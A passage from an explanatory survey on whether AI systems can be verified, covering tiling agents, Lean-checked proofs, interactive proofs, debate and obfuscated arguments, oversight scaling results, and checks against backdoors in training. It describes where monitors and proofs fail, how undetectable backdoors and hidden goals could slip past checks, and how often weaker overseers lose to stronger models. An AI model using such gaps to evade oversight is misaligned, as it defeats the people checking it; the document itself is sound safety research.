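No computer can calculate the probabilities this approach relies on, and agents that use them fall into a probabilistic version of the procrastination paradox. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* reports that many of the problems with proof carry over directly to early probabilistic logics.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a method that a computer can in principle run to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. The method, called a logical inductor, revises the probabilities every day as it computes for longer. The probabilities work like prices in a market, where a contract on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The inductor sets the prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

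This condition gives the inductor a form of trust in its future beliefs. If a detective thinks a test is equally likely to raise the probability of Miss Scarlet's guilt to 90% or lower it to 30%, the detective should already put it at 60%. A logical inductor treats the results of its further thinking in roughly the same way. If it learned only that its future self would give a statement a probability above 70%, it would now give it a probability of about 70% or more. This trust is Vingean because the inductor doesn't need to know how its future self will reach that conclusion.

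*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the inductor avoids Löb's theorem because it has only limited-precision access to its future beliefs. The guarantee holds only in the long run. It doesn't specify a day by which the inductor's beliefs will be reliable, and the early ones can be almost anything. A safety case for a particular system needs a guarantee that holds by a known date. The guarantee also covers only beliefs, so a successor that meets it could still have a terrible goal.

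### Agents that keep their own design

A property of an agent "tiles" if an agent that has it would not choose to remove it from its later versions, so that it repeats over time as a tile repeats across a floor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study tiling in agents that maximise expected utility. They say that one agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to change it, the first would prefer to leave it as it is.

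Trust can fail even when both agents have the same goal. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self chooses red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it chooses red. Both versions may reason this way and end up with $5 instead of $10. The agent would rewrite its other self to choose green if it could.

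Demski and colleagues assume that the agent faces no such coordination problems, that nobody punishes it merely for how it thinks, and that each self-modification changes its response to just one situation. Under these assumptions, they prove that an agent using one version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. Such an agent picks the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. It knows the rule that will produce its later actions, but not what those actions will be.

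The proof also needs an assumption that Demski and colleagues consider rather strong. The agent must expect its future choice to be at least as valuable as if it knew which choice was best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error. A self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by at most the size of that error. For the agent to become fully stable, the error must shrink to zero for all self-modifications at once as the agent learns.

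These theorems show when an agent would keep its goal, whether or not that goal is harmful. The proofs use one utility function to evaluate both the agent's current and later actions, so the successor's goal is never in doubt. Tiling makes it more valuable to verify the first system's goals, because the result would remain valid for later versions, but it doesn't provide a way to verify them.

Demski hopes to extend the theory to people deciding whether to trust AI systems, but he writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that researchers could completely solve tiling for agents based on logical induction without learning much about that case. One difficulty is that people are uncertain about their own values. According to his MATS mentor profile, *Abram Demski*, he is currently modeling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when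 the first should trust the second.

### From proof-based agents to trained networks

Löb's theorem restricts an agent that wants to rely on proofs in its own theory. It doesn't similarly limit a person checking a trained network, because a network normally doesn't choose its outputs by proving theorems. For example, a verifier can prove that an aircraft network follows the collision-avoidance rules by analyzing the network's arithmetic, without trusting any reasoning by the network.

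Even if a machine did act on formal proofs, people could use a stronger theory to check it. For example, standard set theory proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is true. A mathematician who accepts set theory could therefore approve a machine that acts on proofs in Peano arithmetic. This advantage would disappear if the machine also used set theory. But people accept set theory partly because generations of mathematicians have used it without finding a contradiction, not because of a proof in set theory, and they could trust the machine's theory in the same way.

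*Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* argues that proof-based agents could do something similar by holding a belief about their logic that is not one of its axioms. A commenter replied that the original proofs still hold unless this belief changes how the agent reasons or acts. This objection seems right, but it applies only to agents that need a proof before they act. Demski has lost interest in the proof-based approach. He thinks it is better to prove safety properties of the whole system than to prove every action safe, and that probabilistic results can be strong enough.

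The best argument for continuing to study proofs is that errors accumulate. Suppose a system redesigns itself a million times, and each redesign independently has a one in a million chance of corrupting its goal. The chance that the goal survives is about 37%. Inductive evidence rarely shows that the chance of error is as low as one in a million, but a proof can eliminate some sources of error. The proof would still depend on the theory being sound, the hardware working and someone having stated the right property.

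Developers could also avoid the countdown by keeping part of the system fixed. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every change a program makes to itself should come with a proof. If people choose the proof checker and the program can never alter it, each new version must meet the same standard as the last, and no version has to show that the checker can be trusted. Ordinary training also has a fixed part, because the network doesn't rewrite the algorithm that trains it. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* therefore suggested concentrating on such systems. Demski answered that unless someone understands the algorithm a network has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views on self-improvement.

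For large trained networks, the more serious difficulty, which comes before self-reference, is that nobody has a description of how the network chooses its actions. Deep Blue's programmers could reason from the fact that it searched for winning positions because they had written the search and the scoring rule, and the plant controller could reason from the fact that its successor acted only on proofs because it had the successor's design. An overseer of a trained network would first have to establish such a description from the weights or behaviour, or else find a way to check the system's claims without knowing what it is aiming at.

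## Can a weak checker verify a strong system that must justify its claims?

An overseer who can't predict a strong system's reasoning may still check its conclusions, because checking an answer can take much less work than finding it. If the system must justify each claim, it has to find the justifications itself, and the overseer needs only a check that rejects bad ones, whatever the system's goals are.

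### Proofs that few people could find

The clearest examples in 2026 came from mathematics. In December, OpenAI released six papers by an internal model on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space matching the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The release included a proof that the conjecture is false, written in Lean, a language for mathematics that a computer can check. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that a public build report records that Lean accepted this proof. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, and other programs can recheck its proofs, according to *Lean*, a talk by its chief architect, de Moura (2026). Checking the proof therefore doesn't require trusting the model or knowing how it found the proof.

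People still have to know what the proof proves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because no proof would pass, but they could miss one that made a statement too easy to prove.

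Some statements are too long to check at a glance. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. In October, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI did not claim that it did.

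A checked proof may also differ from the explanation that comes with it. The Lean proof about four-dimensional spheres uses a different argument from the lead paper, and it doesn't cover the companion papers' claim that infinitely many such spheres exist. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to its written proof. This mismatch doesn't refute the formal theorem, but it shows that certifying an AI system's conclusion doesn't necessarily certify the reasons the system gives in words.

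### Questioning an all-powerful prover

A Lean proof is a fixed text, but in an interactive proof, which Goldwasser and others introduced in 1985, the verifier can also question the prover. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie, and a verifier that runs in polynomial time and chooses its questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement with high probability, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

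The sum-check protocol shows how this can work. Take the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁ + x₂

with arithmetic modulo 101. The prover claims that the values of g at the four points where each variable is 0 or 1 add up to 7. The verifier could add the four values directly (0 + 1 + 2 + 4), but with 40 variables there would be 1.1 trillion of them. The protocol avoids the addition:

1. The prover adds up g over x₂ only and sends the result as a formula in the first variable, 5X + 1.
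2. The verifier substitutes 0 and 1, gets 1 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 7. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40. The formula gives 201, which wraps round to 100, so the prover must now show that g(40, 0) + g(40, 1) = 100.
3. The prover sends a formula for g(40, X), which is 41X + 80. Its values at 0 and 1 are 80 and 121, which add up to 201, or 100 again.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The formula gives 367, which wraps round to 64. The verifier computes g(40, 7) directly, also gets 64, and accepts.

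Suppose the prover had falsely claimed a total of 8. The true formula would fail the first check, so the prover would have to send a different one, such as 6X + 1. Two different straight lines modulo 101 agree at no more than one point, so the verifier's random number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of being that point. Otherwise, the prover has a new false claim to defend. If the number is 40, for example, the prover has to show that the next total is 39 when it is really 100. The second round gives the prover another chance of at most 1 in 101, so the lie succeeds at most about 2% of the time. The verifier can make this probability as small as it likes by using a larger prime.

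The same method can count the bad inputs of the 40-bit network, using a polynomial with 40 variables. With a prime near 2⁶¹, the verifier could confirm a count of zero in 40 rounds and one evaluation of the polynomial, with less than a 1 in 10¹⁶ chance of error.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, according to *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation. Every problem with an interactive proof is also in PSPACE, so theorists write IP = PSPACE. Since PSPACE includes coNP, a safe finite network has a short interactive proof of its safety even if every written proof is extremely long. The theorem also covers Franco and Gershenson's tool-using agents with limited memory and running time.

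The prover may need exponential time. Cryptographers have built "doubly efficient" proof systems, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster, but these can only check computations that were already feasible.

### When the question needs human judgement

The sum-check protocol works because anyone can evaluate g at 40 and 7, even though the original question concerned only 0 and 1. Nobody has a formula like g for "would a lawyer approve this clause?" Complexity theorists represent such a judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. A result relativises if it still holds no matter which oracle the computation can consult. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that IP = PSPACE does not relativise.

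Debate avoids this problem by adding a second prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI systems to play a zero-sum game in which they argue in short, alternating statements, and a human then judges which gave the most true and useful information.

For example, suppose one debater claims to know the result of a computation with a million steps. It states the result at the halfway point, the opponent picks the half that contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 rounds, only one step is left for the judge to check. In theory, this kind of argument between optimal debaters lets a polynomial-time judge decide any problem in PSPACE, and this result does relativise.

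The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues add that real debaters would need equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them would have to be truthful. Irving and colleagues expected honesty to win because they thought lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but this may not be true of every subject.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

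*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. A fast test tells both debaters that the number is not prime, so they know that at least one range contains a factor. But finding out which would require factoring the number, which neither can do. The honest debater has to guess a range, and the dishonest one can then divide that range in the same way.

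*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), removed the need for unlimited computing power. In its protocols, an honest debater can win using a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But to avoid obfuscation, the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the argument is short in a form that another AI system could judge.

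### Probabilities instead of refutations

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, recursive form but no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges the final subclaim. The prover's first reward depends on how closely the estimator's initial probability for the whole claim agrees with the prover's answer. In later rounds, the prover gains only by correctly identifying the direction of an error.

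In the factoring example, the estimator can report that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and assign each a 10% chance. The prover hasn't located the factor either, so it can't reliably identify a probability that is wrong by much.

The theorem guarantees that an honest prover can win under two assumptions. The first, provability, is that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. The second, stability, limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

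For example, suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. Reversing a random quarter of the supportive studies always removes the majority, although each one has only a 25% chance of being reversed, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. By contrast, if an argument has ten steps that must all be right, a 1% chance of error in each can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong. Here ρ is 10, the worst possible value for ten subclaims.

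Debate requires a lot of computation when ρ is large. An honest prover can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds. If ρ is 4 and d is 10, this minimum is about 1 in 4 million. The estimator has to keep the prover's undeserved gains below this minimum, and its computation grows with the inverse square of the limit on those gains, which is a factor of more than 10 trillion in this example. Each extra subclaim per round also multiplies the computation by 8, so ten extra subclaims multiply it by about a billion. The protocol therefore saves work only if ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, which rules out ordinary chains of deduction.

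The protocol needs stability only to accept true claims. If a prover uses an unstable argument, the estimator can still win, so the protocol rejects some correct arguments rather than accepting false ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the error.

The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds only on average over questions, so a prover that lied about one question in a billion would lose almost nothing. The sum-check protocol is stronger in this respect because its 2% limit applies to each false claim separately.

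### One prover and a few spot checks

Chen and colleagues avoid the second debater by assuming that the outcome is robust. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same whenever up to a fraction ε of the human answers are changed. In one of their protocols, the verifier then needs only about 1/ε human judgements, however many the full computation would use. The protocol is secure against provers that run in polynomial time. Some condition like robustness is necessary, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all.

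Their example of a difficult task is a long legal contract in which every passage must be right. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This corrects occasional mistakes, but it doesn't reduce the work of checking the contract. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and ten people judge each one. Changing six of the 10,000 answers can reverse the verdict on one passage and therefore on the whole contract. The share of answers that can safely change without affecting the verdict is below 0.06%, so the verifier needs about 1,700 judgements, more than one per passage.

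Robustness and stability both suit claims that rest on a large body of evidence. A claim that something never happens is different, because a single exception makes it false.

### Models that prove their own answers

In 2024, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum proposed self-proving models for questions that have an exact test and need no human judgement. Such a model gives an answer and then proves to a verifier that it is correct, through an interactive proof. The verifier is fixed and written by people, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, and it checks each answer when the model produces it.

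For example, a model might answer that the largest number dividing both 462 and 1,071 is 21, and add that 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. The verifier confirms that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. The equation implies that any number dividing both 462 and 1,071 also divides 21, so none can be larger than 21.

The soundness guarantee holds for every question, however the model was trained. If a backdoor made the model give a wrong answer, the verifier would almost certainly reject that answer, even if nobody could find the backdoor in the weights. The completeness guarantee is weaker, since the model only has to prove its correct answers on typical questions. Training can improve how often it succeeds without affecting soundness.

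The method requires someone to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies verifiers that are themselves trained, which could extend the approach to less formal tasks. But a trained verifier is another learned program, so its reliability needs checking too.

### Measuring oversight across a gap in ability

The theorems are about what an ideal verifier can do. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how weaker models do against stronger ones in four games. They rated the models with Elo scores, as used in chess, and modelled how success at oversight depends on general ability. They then studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step.

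For a gap of 400 Elo points, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Success rate of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

In chess, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9%. Debate was the best of the four games for the overseer, but oversight still failed almost half the time. Oversight succeeds even less often against stronger systems. These rates come from particular games and models available in 2025, so they are more useful as evidence that the type of task matters than as forecasts for any current system.

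Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that a filter much weaker than a model cannot screen out every harmful prompt the model can understand.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Recognising a good computer science paper is easier than writing one, for instance, and testing a new chip is easier than designing it. If he is right, people could delegate much of the research on AI safety to AI systems and check the results.

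John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, identifies this as his main disagreement with Christiano in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). Wentworth thinks most of the goods in his house have flaws that make his life worse, which he didn't notice because he didn't know what to look for. He expects the same to happen with delegated research. In one example, an AI gives him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge best serves his long-term values. He could check every deduction but not the premises, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

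They are partly talking about different things. A buyer may miss many flaws in a fridge and still find it far easier to choose one than to build a better one. So checking can be easier than producing and still miss too many flaws. The comparison with producing matters for everyday purchases, but for a system that could cause a disaster, the number of missed flaws matters more.

Someone who delegates can also refuse anything unclear. No procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program halts, but a customer can ask for a program that obviously does. This answers many supposed counterexamples, though it also means rejecting some good work. It helps less when a flawed product looks clear, especially if its maker wants to hide the flaw, because the maker chooses the methods and can stick to ones the reviewer finds hard.

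A second AI system could look for the flaws, since a security hole is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. Obfuscated arguments are harder, because everyone may know that a flaw exists and still be unable to locate it. How often obfuscated arguments arise in real research matters more to this dispute than any of the everyday examples.

The mathematics of 2026 supports Christiano when the question can be stated exactly, but Wentworth's argument is strongest when the main difficulty is stating the question, as it is for human values.

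### Claims about goals

An interactive proof can check the claim "I have goal G" only after someone defines G formally, in terms of the network's outputs or internal workings. For a finite network, the proof could then establish, for example, that a specified judge network would approve every output, or that a certain pattern of internal values never occurs. The prover might need an impossible amount of computation, and Wentworth's fridge problem would remain, because people would still have to decide whether the definition captured the goal they cared about.

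Debate doesn't need a formal definition, since a human judges the final step. But "this model has no harmful goal" is a claim about every part of the network and every situation it might face. A prover could divide it into claims about separate parts that each looked harmless, as in the factoring example. If the harmful goal depended on how the parts worked together, it's possible that neither debater would know where the argument failed. Prover-estimator debate could reject this argument, but it might also reject the same argument from a model that was harmless, because every subclaim has to be true.

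A model's claim that it misbehaves on some input is much easier to check than a claim that it never misbehaves. The model can supply the input, and the checker can test the claim with one run.

A strong system may also be unable to prove claims about itself. A network that can answer questions about law or physics may have little information about how its own weights produce its behaviour, so even an honest statement about its goal could be wrong. Developers could train a separate system to examine the weights and act as the prover, but that system would need to understand the network well enough to justify every subclaim.

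These protocols check claims, and a system can make true claims while pursuing a goal that nobody asked about. *AI safety via debate* warns that training could be unsafe even if the final result is aligned. If an overseer required a proof before every action, a hidden goal could influence only which of the approved actions the system takes. But for most of what people want AI systems to do, nobody can yet write down what the proof would have to show.

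## Under what assumptions could verification escape these limits?

The impossibility results apply to a verifier that must be right about every program in a class, on every input, with no help from whoever built the program. Developers can escape some of the limits by dropping one of these requirements, but the verifier then usually covers fewer programs or proves less about them.

### One theorem, three arguments

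In the first version of the argument, from March 2026, Agarwal presents a three-way trade-off in which no verifier can be sound, general and tractable at once. "General" means that the verifier accepts every aligned system and covers every possible input. Agarwal argues separately for each pair of properties that a verifier with both can't have the third, and calls these three claims independent barriers. But the claims are logically equivalent, since each means that no verifier has all three properties, so a good argument for one is enough to establish them all.

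Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time verifier can be both sound and complete for them unless P equals NP.

The argument against generality fails. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves a network's outputs unchanged. Agarwal argued that a sound verifier must give the original and modified networks the same verdict, although one might be aligned and the other not. But the theorem also assumes that alignment is a semantic property, and two networks with identical outputs can't differ in a semantic property. No definition of alignment satisfies both assumptions. A revision in May 2026 dropped this argument and replaced generality with completeness.

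The argument against soundness applies only to black-box testing, as the threshold program showed, but Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the network itself. The overall conclusion therefore depends on NP-hardness alone, and it holds only if P and NP differ.

Agarwal also suggests that restricting the inputs to a bounded region restores soundness and tractability, but this also requires a verifier that can leave difficult cases undecided, because networks that encode 3-SAT formulas are hard to verify even when every input lies between 0 and 1.

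### Building from proved parts

Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but developers can restrict which programs they build. Melo and colleagues propose starting with a few models and operations that provably have some property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, so nobody needs to verify it afterwards.

This works well for simple properties such as halting, since a finite stack of layers halts if each layer does. Similarly, if a network is supposed to output a probability, the designer can add a last step that replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. Every output is then between 0 and 1, whatever the weights are.

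Melo and colleagues extend this idea to alignment by adding a filter. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a prepared answer that the judge is known to accept. The filter works on any model that halts, even one with an undetectable backdoor. The backdoor's trigger could still change the output, but only to something the judge accepts.

The filter adds computation to every run, and the prepared answers may be less useful than the ones they replace. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the main difficulty is defining the judge. A filter that examines one output at a time can also miss harm that an agent causes through a series of acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues suggest forcing an agent to reach one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, so that human specialists could examine each one. Such an agent could not work indefinitely on open-ended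 tasks.

No frontier model is built from parts that guarantee honesty or harmlessness. A model's honesty depends on billions of weights set during training, not on individual operations such as matrix multiplication. Developers could allow only weights that preserve honesty, but they would first have to know which ones do. Programs that are harmless separately may also be harmful together. For example, a program that drafts emails and a program that sends them could each be harmless, but together they could send threats.

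### Asking the builder for a proof

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code for running programs from unknown suppliers. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the policy, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The owner doesn't need to trust the supplier or monitor the program as it runs.

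The supplier has to find the proof that a program is safe. Suppliers can avoid the problem of undecidability by choosing programs that they know how to prove safe. The verifier is incomplete because it rejects safe programs that arrive without a proof.

Early experiments used short programs that filter network traffic, and the main practical difficulty was generating the proofs. AI has made this much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem.

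The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs and check for failures. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers turned each test into a statement that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude proved such statements for 239 entry points in a few weeks. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have established the same result.

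The proofs total about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

As with the Lean proofs in mathematics, nobody has to read these proofs to trust them, because the kernel of a proof system called Rocq checked them. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that such checkers make proof-writing an ideal task for language models, even if the models sometimes produce nonsense.

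The guarantees still depend on a mathematical model of the computer. The model describes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. Most real deployments use other processors, such as x86, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the two companies believe is the first published machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program of this kind. The proof covers the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

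Verified programs can still fail in parts their proofs don't cover. kirancodes.me describes a test in which Claude attacked a verified file-compression library overnight with 16 fuzz testers. The experimenter had removed the theorems so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up. According to jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. Claude found two bugs, both outside the parts the proofs covered, including one in the runtime software the library relied on.

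Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications and models. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technology in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but takes little confidence from the bare claim that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

These methods could make AI systems safer in some respects. For example, someone could prove that the software running a network computes exactly what the weights specify, or that an agent's tools never delete files outside one folder. But the fuzz tests already defined what counted as a failure, and people had written the libraries to work for explainable reasons. A language model's developers have no comparable definition of honesty. They also don't know why the model gives its answers, so they have little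 advantage over a customer in finding a proof.

### Checking the training run

A developer may be able to prove how a network was made even if they can't prove anything about the finished network. The undetectable backdoor in random cosine units works only if the trainer controls the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to prevent this. The customer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together.

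In a simple version of the shared method, each server picks a number from 0 to 100 and locks it in before seeing the others. The servers then reveal their numbers and add them modulo 101. If every server reveals its number and at least one picked its number at random, the total is random, even if all the other servers conspired.

The trainer must also prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Interactive proofs can establish this in principle, but they require considerably more work from the trainer than the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limit, which is that the customer must already know which algorithm to use. The method suits a bank that has chosen its algorithm and only needs computing power. But if the bank is paying for expertise, the trainer also chooses the algorithm, and might choose one that makes a backdoor possible.

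Repeating only parts of the training takes less computation. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to do this in 2023, called proof-of-training-data. The trainer gives the inspector the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at many points during training. The inspector picks some intervals between saved copies, repeats the training for those intervals and checks that the results match.

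Suppose there are 10,000 intervals and the trainer falsified 100 of them. Repeating 300 random intervals takes 3% of the original computation and has about a 95% chance of including at least one false interval. If the trainer falsified only one, the chance falls to 3%. The inspector must also tolerate small mismatches because different hardware rounds numbers differently, and the trainer must share data it may want to keep secret.

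Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a signature backdoor can survive when customers train the delivered network a little further themselves, so customers can't rely on such training to disrupt a backdoor.

Verifying a training run can stop a dishonest trainer from tampering with the model, provided that the agreed data and algorithm contain no hidden tricks. It can't rule out a bad goal that honest training produced. The CoinRun agents, for instance, would still have learned the wrong goal even if a complete record had proved that every update followed the agreed algorithm.

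The record would still help an inspector, who would only have to find bad behaviour in an honestly trained network. That may be much easier than finding behaviour that someone has hidden. The record would help more if researchers had independent reasons to expect the training method to produce good goals, but nobody has yet shown this for a frontier model.

### Guarantees about a model of the world

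Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

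For a chemical plant, the world model might be a set of equations describing how the pressure responds to each valve, with a range of values for anything that engineers can't measure exactly. The specification might require the pressure to stay below some limit. A large AI system could design a small controller and prove that it meets the specification. Nobody would then need to verify the large system, because only the controller would operate the plant.

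Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) criticises this approach and related proposals. Its main objection is that proofs apply to mathematical models, and models of the physical world are only approximations. The most serious threats are also among the hardest to model. Proving that an engineered virus will harm nobody, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body. A proof about a physical machine also stops applying if somebody modifies the machine, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

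The objection matters even when the world model is quite good. Suppose a proof bounds the risk of an accident at one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall risk could then be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure in the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Their framework allows weaker and stronger versions of each part, so a developer can begin with a rough model and a bound on probability. This approach is reasonable if the alternative is no guarantee, but it gives up the certainty that makes proofs attractive.

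Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much easier in time to help. The no-crash proofs are strong evidence against that doubt for ordinary software, but they do less to answer the objection about the physical world. Bugs still appeared in parts of a system that the proofs had left out, even though engineers design processors to follow a written specification, which nobody has for the human body.

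Developers can reduce the problem by choosing properties that depend on little of the world. Proving that a DNA synthesizer never makes a sequence on a forbidden list mainly requires a model of the machine, while proving that nobody ever falls ill because of it also requires a model of biology and of what people do with the DNA. The narrower property is much easier to prove, but it offers no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

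### Training networks to be checkable

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. Training can penalise ReLU units whose input sums could be either positive or negative, which leaves branch and bound with fewer cases to check. With 20 such units, there are at most about a million cases. Training can also penalise the worst output that a verifier's bounds allow, so that the bounds become tight enough to prove the property.

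Training a network to be verifiable can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma and colleagues (2024) trained networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. Good ordinary networks get more than 95% of these right. Networks trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 got about 80% right, and a verifier could prove that they were both correct and robust on about 63% of photographs. For changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were about 53% and 35%.

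Making a network readable is a different aim and may take fewer resources. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with almost all their weights fixed at zero. People could trace the circuits for some simple tasks, but the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. By contrast, Cammarata's more readable image model was no larger than the original. Neither result shows what resources it would take to make a whole frontier model readable, or whether a readable model would be easy to verify.

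Training a network against a detection tool may hide a trait from the tool instead of removing it. A sound verifier avoids this problem because a network can pass only if it has the property, at least in the mathematical model that the verifier uses. But a sound verifier needs a formal definition of the property, and nobody has one for good goals. The interpretability tools that researchers might use to look for goals are not sound.

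The escapes differ in how much they reveal about goals:

| Assumption | Limit it escapes | Price | Goals or behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier may reject good programs | Undecidability and the NP-hardness of exact verification | Some safe systems get no certificate | Either, if someone can define the property formally |
| Developers use only proved parts | Undecidability for arbitrary programs | Training has less freedom, and the method has worked only for simple properties | Behaviour |
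| A judge filters every output | The need to find bad inputs in advance | Someone has to define the judge, and every run costs more | Behaviour |
| The builder supplies a proof | The verifier's cost of finding a proof | The builder must know why the program works, and someone must write the specification | Behaviour, in the examples so far |
| The trainer proves how training went | Backdoors that depend on secretly chosen random numbers | More computation and disclosure of data | Neither, only the network's history |
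| The world model is accurate | The difficulty of predicting effects in an open-ended world | The guarantee may fail wherever the model is wrong | Behaviour |
| Training makes the network easy to verify | Worst-case hardness, for many of the resulting networks | Lower accuracy | Behaviour |
| Training makes the network readable | Some of the difficulty of interpreting weights | Possibly much more computation, and no proof | Possibly goals |
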